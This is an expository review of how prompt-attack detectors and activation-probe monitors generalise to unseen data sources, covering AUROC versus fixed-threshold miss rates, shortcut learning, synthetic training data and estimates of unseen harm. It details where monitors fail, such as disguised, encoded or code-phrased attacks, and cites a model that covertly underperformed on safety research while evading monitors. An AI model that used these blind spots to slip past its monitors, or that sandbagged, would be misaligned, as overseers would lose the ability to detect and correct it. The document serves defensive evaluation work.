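Six datasets, including Mosscap, contain only attacks. Probes trained without each dataset in turn missed 1%, 9%, 21%, 29%, 44% and 57% of the attacks in the omitted dataset. Across all six, the probes missed about 25% of 23,120 attacks, and they wrongly flagged about 7% of the prompts in the harmless datasets. If the attacks were independent, the 25% would be accurate to within about half a percentage point. But a prediction for a seventh source would rest on only six miss rates. Their simple average is 27%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 49%, which assumes the six datasets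 are a random sample of possible sources.

The 8.4-point fall in AUROC understates the problem because, as Fomin explains, easy harmless datasets pull the overall gap towards zero. Even with Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, left out of training, the probe correctly classified 99.6% of its questions as harmless. An attack counts as correctly ranked whenever it outscores a harmless question, and questions like these are easy to outscore. Within BIPIA, a dataset that hides instructions in emails, tables and code, the AUROC was only 0.655.

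### Learning where a prompt came from

Shortcut learning is a likely reason for the drop. It occurs when a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but has little to do with what the label means. After Fomin merged two similar password datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts. A classifier can label prompts from those 11 correctly by recognising their source, for example by associating Enron's formatting with the "harmless" label. With Enron left out, most of the emails in training were attacks, which may be why the probe flagged 17% of Enron's harmless emails.

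Fomin tested how recognisable the sources were by training a second classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

Fomin also measured how much the attack classifier depended on particular datasets. For this, a sparse autoencoder broke the activations into features that are easier to interpret. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a classifier trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The feature's retention is

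$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means that the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classed these as shortcuts. One kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out. The share classed as shortcuts would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

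This doesn't prove that shortcuts caused the drop. When Fomin deleted all 14 features, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore makes no causal claim. Removing the directions in the activations that best identified the datasets slightly reduced accuracy, which suggests that information about source partly overlaps with information about harm. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried gained more than 0.7 points. Whatever the cause, the detectors did perform worse on unseen datasets, and nobody has yet shown how to prevent this.

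### A good ranking with a bad threshold

AUROC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, while a deployed classifier uses one, and performance at that threshold can be very different from what the AUROC suggests. In an invented example, a classifier flags prompts that score above 0.8. Of all harmless prompts, 99% score 0.2 and 1% score 0.9, so its false positive rate is 1%. The attacks it catches score 0.95, and the ones it misses score 0.5.

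A caught attack outscores every harmless prompt. A missed attack still outscores 99% of them. If $m$ is the miss rate, then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-m) \times 1 + m \times 0.99 = 1 - 0.01\,m.$$

The classifier misses 5% of attacks on a familiar dataset and 60% on a new one, but its AUROC falls only from 0.9995 to 0.994. A reader who saw only the AUROC would think almost nothing had changed. Even a classifier that missed every attack in this way would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

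Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a real case nearly as extreme. They tested detectors that read a model's internal signals against 12 families of published jailbreaks. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and harmful prompts. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family. It caught only 11.4% of that family's attacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5.4% of real users' harmless prompts, but caught every attack at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. Most of these attacks scored higher than about 92% of the harmless prompts but just below the highest-scoring 5%.

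The developer could not have known to choose the lower threshold without labelled cases from the new source, because the right threshold differs between sources. In Fomin's experiment, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three released detectors to give a 1% false positive rate on one benchmark, and found miss rates from 1% to 97% on other datasets.

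Thresholds also fail to carry over to new sources of harmless prompts. A developer usually sets a threshold by scoring a set of harmless prompts and choosing the score that, say, 5% of them exceed. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this for MTK with 200 of Dolly's curated instructions, the detector wrongly flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on which of four models it was reading. Chance variation in a sample of 200 could explain rates only up to about 9%.

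The mistake also makes the miss rate look better. With the Dolly threshold on Llama 2, MTK missed an average of 3.5% of attacks across the 12 families but flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. When the researchers reset the threshold on real users' prompts, false positives fell to about 5% and the average miss rate rose to 43%. At a target of 1% false positives, every detector of this type missed at least 58% of attacks on average, although they had AUROCs as high as 0.96.

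### Missed attacks on code and false alarms on law

Data from a new source can raise a detector's miss rate, its false positive rate or both. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained prompt-injection detectors on general text and tested them in four specialist fields, with 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts in each. These are the results for DistilBERT, a small language model they trained as a detector, averaged over five training runs.

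| Field | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Law | 0.8% | 25.4% |
| Finance | 0% | 1.0% |
| Code | 56.5% | 2.9% |

The average miss rate of 14% and false positive rate of 7% are not representative of any of the four fields. The detector would miss most of these attacks on a coding assistant and block a quarter of the harmless texts in a service for lawyers. Both of these error rates varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 20 percentage points. A simpler detector based on word frequencies also had a high false positive rate on legal text but missed only 8.4% of the attacks on code, so the high miss rate on code was partly due to DistilBERT itself.

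The harmless texts came from existing collections, including European Court of Human Rights cases, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks. The 56.5% is therefore the miss rate on attacks that one model phrased in the language of code. Attacks written by people could be easier or harder to catch.

### One generator and one template are one source

If a developer generates 100,000 harmful prompts with one model and one set of instructions, the prompts are a single dataset in Fomin's sense. The generator tends to repeat certain phrases, lengths and ways of making a request sound harmful. A random split puts these patterns in both the training and test data, so a high score may only show that the classifier has learned to recognise them. HaloGuard's split kept related records together, but its training and test data still came from the same pipeline.

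*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) shows how misleading a random split can be. Akhi built 5,441 prompts from templates and trained a detector on them. The detector made no errors on a random split, but 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. In a second test, with new documents, new wordings and three attack types absent from training, it missed 34% of attacks. It missed 78% of 60 human-written injections from a public dataset.

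The detector had learned more than exact sentences. When Akhi repeated the second test, the detector caught all the new wordings of familiar types, and every attack it missed belonged to one of the three types absent from the training data. The human-written injections may have differed from the training data in type as well as style, so the 78% doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

Another of Akhi's experiments comes closer to isolating a shortcut. Akhi added 24 disguised attacks to the training data, 15 of them encoded, for example as reversed text. On a new set of encoded prompts, the share of attacks caught rose from 23% to 96%. But the share of harmless encoded prompts that the detector allowed fell from 92% to 9%, which a test set made only of attacks would not have revealed. All the encoded examples in training were attacks, so the detector had apparently learned to treat encoding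 itself as harmful.

Synthetic harmless examples have a similar limit. Shire and Kim added 419 specially written harmless prompts about security to the training data of their best detector. Its false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on other specially written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on security-related prompts from public collections.

Training on synthetic harmful prompts and real harmless ones would be the worst arrangement. A classifier could then get every answer right by recognising model-written text, and it would miss harmful requests that people typed themselves. Generating the harmless examples with the same pipeline, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers, removes this particular shortcut. A developer can also hold out all the examples from one generator, one set of templates or, as Anthropic did with its red teamers, one author.

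### Whether deployment is milder than a missing dataset

Testing a detector on a dataset left out of its training may be harder than deployment. A company can train on examples in its own product's format, and it trains its final classifier on every dataset, including those held out during testing. Public datasets also have oddities, such as one system prompt repeated ten thousand times, that real traffic may lack.

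*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) offers some support for this objection. Liu compared 15 released detectors at thresholds that gave 1% false positives on each test. PIGuard, whose training data included more than a thousand full BIPIA inputs, caught 95.1% of BIPIA attacks but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of AI agents using tools. Horizon-Labs trained a detector on inputs like those that agents receive, but on none of the benchmarks. It caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo attacks and all of those in a second agent benchmark. A detector's performance may therefore drop little on a new dataset if the format is similar to that of its training data.

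The test can also be too lenient. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful content, so leaving out only one keeps similar examples in the training data. When Fomin removed the whole category, average accuracy on these requests fell from 71% to 45%. None of these tests includes attackers who adapt to the detector. Fomin accepts that the method can be too strict or too lenient, depending on how the datasets compare with real traffic.

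A random sample of real harmful cases from a deployed service would show which predicted miss rate is closer to the real one for that service. The sample would have to include cases the classifier let through, and the developer's threshold would have to stay unchanged. The sample could be small. If the random split predicted a 1% miss rate and leave-one-dataset-out testing predicted 25%, then 20 real cases would probably include no misses if the first prediction were right and about five if the second were. A company with dated records of past incidents could also train the classifier on the earlier ones and test it on the later ones.

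The published studies don't have such a sample. Tehabsim and colleagues used real users' prompts to measure false positives, but their attacks came from published collections. *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), explains that privacy rules and contracts can prevent people from reading production traffic at all. With no labelled production data, it used leave-one-dataset-out testing on 13 public datasets as a substitute. The three open safety classifiers it examined missed between 46% and 59% of harmful inputs on average, but those averages give every dataset equal weight, and the kinds of input in the datasets would not be equally common in real traffic.

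## Monitoring probes trained on synthetic conversations: how far coverage extends

A company without labelled production data can still train a monitor by having a model write the training conversations. Developers often do this for probes, which read a model's internal activations. Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers include a probe, and Google uses probes in Gemini. Real use will include kinds of conversation that the developer didn't ask the model to write. In recent experiments, how well a probe worked on such conversations depended heavily on what it was meant to detect.

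### How a probe learns from model-written text

As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, each with 8,192 activations per token. To train a probe, a developer has a generator model write conversations with and without some property, runs them through the model to be monitored, and saves the activations from one layer. This process doesn't change the monitored model.

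The simplest probe has one weight for each of those numbers. If $a_i$ is the list of activations for token $i$, $\theta$ is the list of weights and the conversation has $n$ tokens, the score is

$$s(x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta \cdot a_i + b\right),$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ until conversations with the property score near 1 and the rest score near 0. More elaborate probes replace the plain average with one that gives some tokens more weight. All of them are cheap, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway.

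The monitored model reads the training conversations but did not write them, so researchers call the data off-policy. A probe meant to detect that a model is deceiving someone might instead learn to detect that the model is reading about deception. Kirch and colleagues studied this problem in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* (2026). According to Checkervarty's *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), they found that the method of generating the data matters most for behaviours defined by a response's intent rather than its surface form.

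### An AUROC of 0.92 and a miss rate of 57%

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training samples. It first invented pairs of situations with similar subjects and people, such as a teacher who finds illegal chemical waste on a beach and a teacher whose pupils have lost interest in composting. It then wrote a short text for each situation, varying the tone, length, style and language. Pairing the situations made it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic. GPT-4o still often used words that revealed how high the stakes were, like "crisis" and "minor", so the researchers removed the samples with the most telltale words.

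McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on about 6,500 conversations from six outside datasets, including doctors' reports, chatbot conversations and social media posts about mental health. One of the six, a collection of tool-using agents, is itself synthetic. The main probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on new synthetic samples and averaged 0.916 on the outside datasets. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor caught 55% but used far more compute. The team concluded that such probes can't be used alone where a false alarm affects users, but could serve as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20–40%.

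Half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes. This doesn't affect the miss rate, but it makes the share of correct flags much higher than it would be if high-stakes conversations were rare. With equal classes, 43 out of every 44 flags would be right. If one real conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the same probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes cases in 100,000 conversations and raise 999 false alarms, so about 4% of its flags would be right.

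GPT-4o also labelled the test data. When members of the team labelled 20 samples from each dataset, they agreed with GPT-4o about 87% of the time and with each other about 78% of the time. Label errors can lower or raise the measured miss rate. A real miss will count as a correct pass if the probe has learned GPT-4o's mistakes, and a correct pass can count as a miss if only GPT-4o is wrong.

Removing ambiguous cases probably makes the miss rate look too low. GPT-4o rated the stakes from 1 to 10, and the team discarded everything it scored from 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence, but real traffic includes those cases. If a quarter of real high-stakes conversations were ambiguous and the probe missed 80% of them, its overall miss rate would be $0.75 \times 57\% + 0.25 \times 80\% = 63\%$.

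The team further trained the synthetic-data probe on real conversations from the same sources as the test sets. As few as 32 of these, half of them high-stakes, raised the AUROC, and with more the probe overtook the best language-model monitor. The synthetic training still helped when 256 such conversations were available. Sixteen positive examples are easy to find for a common property like high stakes, but a company whose harm occurs ten times in ten million exchanges might take months to find that many.

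With even fewer real cases, a developer can ask a model for variations on them. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tried this on spam detection, starting with one to ten real spam emails. Doubling the number of examples with GPT-4o-mini raised the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by about 10 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real emails. Multiplying the examples by 10 or 20 gave worse results. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, and the probes had apparently begun to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

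### How many synthetic examples are enough

Checkervarty asked whether a developer should generate many kinds of conversation or many examples of each kind. The experiment covered three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. It tested probes, mainly on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, on 14 distributions with 6,462 conversations in total. Four came from McKenzie and colleagues. Each instruction-following distribution contained one kind of failure, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering the previous question again.

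Four generator models wrote the training data, and Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 samples at a time. A general prompt gave the generator only the concept and one example. A detailed prompt also described each kind of conversation in the test distributions. The table gives the average AUROC across the four generators.

| Concept | Test distributions | 10 samples, detailed prompt | 80 samples, detailed prompt | 590 samples, detailed prompt | 590 samples, general prompt |
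|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Following instructions | 6 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

For the first two concepts, 80 samples were nearly as good as 590. Instruction probes kept improving on average as samples were added with either prompt, but they did much better with the detailed prompt, which specified the failures to write about. Instruction probes trained on 590 samples from the general prompt did no better than those trained on 80 from the detailed one. Probes trained on the test distributions reached about 0.98 for every concept, so a probe can learn the instruction task.

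To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each with

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}},$$

where $A(n)$ is the AUROC after $n$ samples, $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level that the curve approaches, and $k$ sets its steepness. When $n = m$, the fraction is exactly half of $U - L$, so $m$ is the number of samples that delivers half of the possible gain. (This $m$ is unrelated to the miss rate.) Its median was 22 for high-stakes and harmful-reply probes and 164 for instruction probes.

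These results are a little better than a developer without real data could expect. The detailed prompt describes the test conversations, and nobody can write such a prompt for a harm they haven't thought of. Checkervarty also used 290 to 1,908 real labelled examples per concept to decide when to stop training each probe.

### When one kind of example can replace another

The instruction tests contained six kinds of conversation and the others four, a difference too small to explain the sevenfold gap in the number of samples needed. To investigate, Checkervarty sorted the samples in each training set by the test distribution they resembled, then trained three probes for each distribution: one on only the matching samples, one on the full mixture, and one on the mixture without the matching samples.

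- $R$ is the number of mixed samples needed to match one sample of the right kind. More precisely, it is the half-gain size for the mixture divided by the half-gain size for the matching kind alone. If the kinds are interchangeable, $R = 1$. If six equally common kinds teach a probe nothing about each other, only one mixed sample in six is useful, so $R = 6$.
- $G$ is the share of the mixture's AUROC gain that remains after the matching kind has been removed.
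- $T$ is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. A value of 0.5 means that nothing transfers.

Checkervarty calculated all three for generated samples and again for samples from the same sources as the test data. The second set is called "real" below, although it includes some model-written text.

| Concept | $R$, generated | $R$, real | $G$, generated | $G$, real | $T$, generated | $T$, real |
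|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Probes for every concept learned almost equally fast from samples of the right kind, reaching half of their gain after 7 to 17 samples. The concepts differed in how much their probes learned from other kinds of samples. This difference accounted for 79% of the gap between instruction probes and the other probes on generated samples, and 66% on real samples.

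A plausible explanation is that high-stakes situations resemble each other across settings. A surgical report and a request to issue a tornado warning differ in format, but both describe what could go wrong, and the monitored model probably represents that danger in a similar way. Failures to follow instructions have much less in common. A probe can detect an unjustified refusal from phrases such as "I can't help with that", but those phrases don't help it detect a fluent answer that contradicts the user's document. On real samples, a probe trained on refusals performed close to chance on every other instruction failure. Developers therefore need to train an instruction monitor on examples of each failure, whereas they can leave some kinds of situation out of a high-stakes monitor's training data with little loss in performance.

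A probe trained on one of the four high-stakes distributions does well on the others, so the four are close to being a single kind, despite their different formats. The six instruction failures are much closer to being six separate kinds. A developer can measure this by training a probe on one group and testing it on another, but can't tell it from a list of topics.

Checkervarty suggests estimating the cost of poor transfer before any real data exists, with the rule

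$$\hat R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T),$$

where $K$ is the number of kinds. The rule gives 1 for perfect transfer and $K$ for none. On real samples, its estimate was within a factor of two of the measured $R$ for 12 of the 14 distributions. On generated samples, which are all that a developer without real data would have, it managed this for only 8 of 13. For instructions it predicted 3.0, while the median across distributions was 6.3.

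A possible explanation is that $T$ in the table was higher on generated samples than on real ones for all three concepts, so synthetic conversations made the kinds look more alike than they were. One model wrote every kind in a given set, and a probe may have learned that model's habits in writing positive or negative examples, much as Fomin's detectors could learn which dataset a prompt came from. A developer who tests transfer only on synthetic data will probably overestimate how well a probe detects the kinds left out of training.

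All these figures are AUROCs or derived from them, so they don't give the miss rate on a kind of example absent from the training data. To estimate that rate, a developer would need to repeat the experiment with a fixed threshold and count the misses.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind did count misses at a fixed threshold in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included 1,928 short attack prompts that security experts curated and labelled, plus 41 synthetic conversations in which the user's intent became clear only after several turns. The table compares a standard probe with the one the team selected for further work.

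| Test attacks | Similar examples in training | Standard probe missed | Selected probe missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | Yes | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Conversations over several turns | A few | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | No | 87.9% | 3.0% |
| Short prompts with known jailbreaks | No | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Short prompts disguised by Gemini | No | 43.4% | 42.5% |

The selected probe's overall miss rate could be anywhere from 2% to 42%, depending on the mix of attacks. Both probes wrongly flagged less than 1% of ordinary short prompts.

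The improvement on long prompts came from a change in the probe's design. The long test prompts contained a harmful request somewhere in ordinary code, up to about a million tokens in all. The standard probe combines information from all the tokens, which can dilute a short harmful passage. The selected probe scores every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest score, so the amount of harmless code around the request matters much less. It was trained only on short prompts. Training the standard probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much.

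No such fix worked for the disguised requests. One variant missed only 3.9% of them, but it wrongly flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts. However, the selected probe missed prompts with known jailbreaks less often than plain short attacks, even though its training data contained no such jailbreaks. This may be because jailbreak text is conspicuous. So a developer can't assume that a probe will miss unfamiliar kinds of attack more often than familiar ones.

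The evidence is thinner than the paper's sample sizes suggest. Kramár and colleagues list 320 multi-turn attacks and 1,718 long ones in the test data, but the published percentages fit totals of 259 and 231. With 68 misses in 259 multi-turn attacks, the 95% interval for the miss rate is roughly 21% to 32%. Models also generated the multi-turn conversations and built the long prompts, so the miss rates on real attacks of these kinds are unknown.

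Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, had both synthetic and deployment data for the same harm. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 52,387 conversations, about half from deployment and a third from an automated red-teaming system. At the same thresholds, the probe performed worse on the deployment data than on the synthetic data. This comparison is more direct than the one for Claude Code's auto mode, where the real and synthetic cases involved different behaviours, but the mix of cyberattacks could still have differed between the two sources.

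Overall, the probe missed 6.9% of harmful passages in the test conversations. A model judge labeled the passages, and Alfano and colleagues excluded any on which the judge's reasoning could lead to different verdicts, so the 6.9% covers only clear cases. With the thresholds unchanged, the probe missed 21% of 1,000 single harmful requests from a public benchmark. It had been trained on long sessions with an AI agent, so short, isolated requests were a new format.

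### Estimating the share of harm that is still unseen

These experiments measure performance on kinds of harm that the researchers knew about and deliberately left out. A developer also needs to know what share of real harm belongs to kinds missing from its tests, because the upper limit on the miss rate depends on that share. The developer can estimate it from real incidents.

Coverage is simple to estimate if the developer has already fixed its test set. Suppose 40 of 52 randomly collected real incidents belong to kinds in the synthetic test. The estimated coverage is then 77%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 88%.

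Most companies would then add the 12 surprises to the test set. Every known incident would now belong to a tested kind, and the same calculation would give a coverage of 100%, which is obviously too high. The Good–Turing estimate corrects for this. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It says that the probability that the next incident will be of a new kind is about

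$$\hat U = \frac{N_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of incidents and $N_1$ is the number whose kind appears exactly once.

Here is an invented log of 52 incidents.

| Kinds | Incidents of each kind | Total incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 common kinds | 17, 12 and 7 | 36 |
| 5 kinds that appear twice | 2 | 10 |
| 6 kinds that appear once | 1 | 6 |

The estimate is $6/52 = 11.5\%$, or about 12%. To see why it works, take one incident out of the log and ask whether its kind appears among the other 51. For the six incidents that are alone in their kind, it doesn't. For the other 46, it does. So if the company had collected 51 of these incidents and then met the last one, it would have had a 6 in 52 chance of being surprised. The algebra agrees. If kind $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of all incidents, then the expected value of $N_1/N$ is

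$$\sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^{N-1},$$

which is exactly the expected share of harm belonging to kinds that are absent from a sample of $N-1$ incidents.

With so few incidents, the estimate is rough. A common approximation for its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{N_1(1 - N_1/N) + 2N_2}}{N},$$

where $N_2$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. Here it is 7.5 percentage points, so the unseen share could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 26%.

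The effect of the unseen share on the overall miss rate depends on how well the probe transfers to unseen kinds. If the probe misses 5% of the kinds in the log and 10% of unseen kinds, as might happen for a concept with good transfer, its overall miss rate is $0.885 \times 5\% + 0.115 \times 10\% = 5.6\%$. If it misses 80% of unseen kinds instead, the overall rate is 13.6%.

Two recent papers adapt the idea to machine learning. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound on the unseen share that remains valid however often the tester checks it. A company could therefore keep collecting cases until the bound is low enough to release a model, and the bound would still hold. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) counts kinds with too few examples as well as those with none. This is useful for miss rates because one incident can show that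 a kind exists, but estimating how often a classifier misses it takes many more.

### When the estimate fails

The estimated unseen share depends on how reviewers define a kind. In the invented log, the largest kind has 17 incidents. If reviewers count these as 17 separate kinds, $N_1$ rises from 6 to 23 and the estimate rises from 12% to 44%. If they label all 52 incidents "agent exceeded its instructions", the estimate falls to zero. Transfer experiments can make the choice less arbitrary. Two groups of incidents belong together if a classifier trained on one group catches incidents from the other about as often as it catches incidents from its own, at the company's threshold.

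The formula also assumes that incidents are independent draws from a fixed population. Attackers violate both assumptions. If 20 people copy one known method from a forum, the log grows to 72 incidents and the estimate drops to $6/72 = 8\%$, although the company has learned nothing about other methods. If the company then blocks that method, attackers will move to others, some of which may not be in the log. The estimate is more credible for accidental harm by AI agents, at least until a new model starts making different mistakes.

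The most serious problem is that a log contains only the incidents somebody noticed. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had quietly done worse work on some safety research, and that its monitors mostly missed this. Suppose that 30% of harmful cases are of kinds that neither monitors nor users notice. The Good–Turing estimate then applies only to the other 70%, and the true unseen share in the example is $30\% + 0.7 \times 11.5\% = 38\%$. Logging more incidents in the same way would lower the 11.5% but not the 30%.

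## Synthetic examples of rare classes in images and text: what augmentation experiments show

A developer who finds a new kind of harm in a log may have only a few real examples to train on. Adding synthetic examples, a practice known as data augmentation, may help, but checking whether it did requires real cases that were not used in training, and few safety teams have enough of them. Image researchers have sometimes solved this problem by choosing a class that is rare in their training data but common elsewhere.

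### Forty-four deer

*Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (Beery, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studies deer as a rare class in photographs from camera traps, which are cameras that passing animals set off. Only 44 of the 13,553 training images showed deer. Other cameras in the same collection had photographed deer often, so the team could label about 6,000 deer images from new sites for validation and testing.

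The team used video-game software to place 17 deer models in a virtual forest, in varied poses and lighting. Some images imitated flash photographs taken at night, in which the deer's eyes shine. The table shows the classifier's miss rate for deer, which is the share of real deer images it labelled as another animal.

| Deer images in training | Missed at familiar sites | Missed at new sites |
|---|---|---|
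| 44 real | 29% | 78% |
| 100,000 simulated | 94% | 69% |
| Both | 52% | 44% |

With only simulated images of deer, the classifier did slightly better at new sites than with only the 44 real ones, and with both it did much better than with either alone. At familiar sites, adding the simulated images made it worse. Beery and colleagues explain that deer at one site have regular habits, so almost every test image there looked like a training image. The classifier could do well at those sites by memorising the 44 photographs, but the simulated deer forced it to learn something more general.

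A team that tested only at familiar sites would therefore have concluded that simulation made the classifier worse. Testing on familiar sources made the prompt-attack detectors look better than they were, and here it also hid an improvement.

The result is still a little better than a developer with 44 examples could expect, because Beery and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking performance on images from new sites, including real deer. A developer facing a truly rare harm wouldn't have such images.

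### Recognising deer and guessing deer

Adding 100,000 deer also changes how often the classifier sees the answer "deer" in training. If the classifier estimates probabilities well, then for an image $x$,

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{deer}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{other}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{p(x\mid\text{deer})}{p(x\mid\text{other})} + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{deer}}}{\pi_{\text{other}}},$$

where each $\pi$ is a share of the training set. The first term on the right depends on what the animals look like, and the second only on how common they are. Extra deer raise the second term even if they teach the classifier nothing about deer, which has the same effect as lowering a threshold.

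When the team added 1.4 million simulated deer, the miss rate for deer at new sites fell by 88%, to about 9%, but the average error on the other animals rose by 13% because the classifier labeled too many of them as deer. With 100,000 simulated deer, the error on other animals at new sites hardly changed (31.1% before, 30.5% after).

The team also repeated the 44 real photographs until deer were as common in training as they were with the 100,000 simulated deer. This added no new information, and the classifier did worse than when each photograph was included once. So the improvement from the simulated deer did not come only from guessing "deer" more readily.

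The variety of the simulated images mattered more than their number. Training with 120 simulated images cut the miss rate at new sites by 28%, while training with 100,000 cut it by about 40%. With the number held at 100,000, varying the pose, lighting and deer model together worked best. Night scenes had the largest effect. Daytime images alone or night images alone cut the miss rate by about 20%, and an even mix cut it by about 40%. More than half of the real deer in the test appeared at night.

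Adding simulated deer to the training data helped the classifier recognise more real deer, even though simulated and real deer formed almost entirely separate clusters inside the trained network. Synthetic examples can therefore help even when a classifier can distinguish them from real ones.

### A small gain on skin lesions

Recent results from medicine are less encouraging. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh, 2026) trained an image generator on 8,012 photographs of seven types of skin lesion, including 92 of the rarest type, a benign growth called dermatofibroma. The study compared three ways of choosing 8,012 of the generator's 275,472 synthetic images to add to the real ones: at random, by the usual quality score (the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images), or with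 a new algorithm that weighted 15 quality scores separately for each type of lesion.

They measured performance with

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R},$$

where $R$ is recall and $P$ is precision, the share of positive calls that are right. The score gives more weight to recall than to precision. The table shows its average over the seven types on 1,512 real test images, for two classifiers.

| Training images | Swin-B | ResNet-50 |
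|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.515 | 0.558 |
| Real and random synthetic | 0.556 | 0.547 |
| Real and synthetic chosen by FID | 0.570 | 0.558 |
| Real and synthetic chosen by the algorithm | 0.584 to 0.587 | 0.552 |

The main result is that the algorithm beat FID by 0.014 to 0.016 on Swin-B. If precision stays at about 70%, a gain of 0.015 means recall rises by just under two percentage points. The test set has 44 dermatofibromas, so for that class this is less than one extra lesion caught. On ResNet-50, the algorithm did no better than FID, and adding synthetic images brought no clear benefit.

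The gain on Swin-B is statistically significant, but Kumarasinghe and colleagues repeated only the selection of synthetic images, 30 times, and tested every classifier on the same 1,512 photographs. The gain would therefore probably hold for another selection of synthetic images, but the result is much weaker evidence of a gain on new patients. If a classifier caught 22 of the 44 dermatofibromas in this test set, the exact 95% interval for its recall would run from about 35% to 65%. The larger difference between real images alone and real plus synthetic images has no error estimate, because the researchers trained the real-only classifier once.

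Several differences might explain why the deer experiment worked better. The artists who built the deer models knew what deer look like from far more than 44 photographs, whereas the lesion generator had to learn about dermatofibroma from the same 92 images as the classifier. The synthetic lesions also kept the real class proportions, so each set of 8,012 added only about 92 dermatofibromas. Finally, the test photographs came from the same medical-imaging challenge as the training data, so they were more like the deer photographs from familiar sites. A 2021 review by Bissoto and colleagues, cited by Kumarasinghe and colleagues, fits this last explanation. It found that synthetic lesions helped on test images unlike the training data but not on standard ones.

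The choice of generator can matter more than the choice of images. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, compared two synthetic versions of a standard collection of small photographs. When tested on real photographs, classifiers trained on one version did nearly as well as classifiers trained on real photographs, while those trained on the other did much worse and often mistook frogs for birds or cats. All the classes were equally common, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a class is rare.

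### Blatant examples and useful ones

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) studied variety in text for safety detectors. They wanted examples of four faults in a model's answers: hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), toxicity, and unfaithfulness to a document the user supplied.

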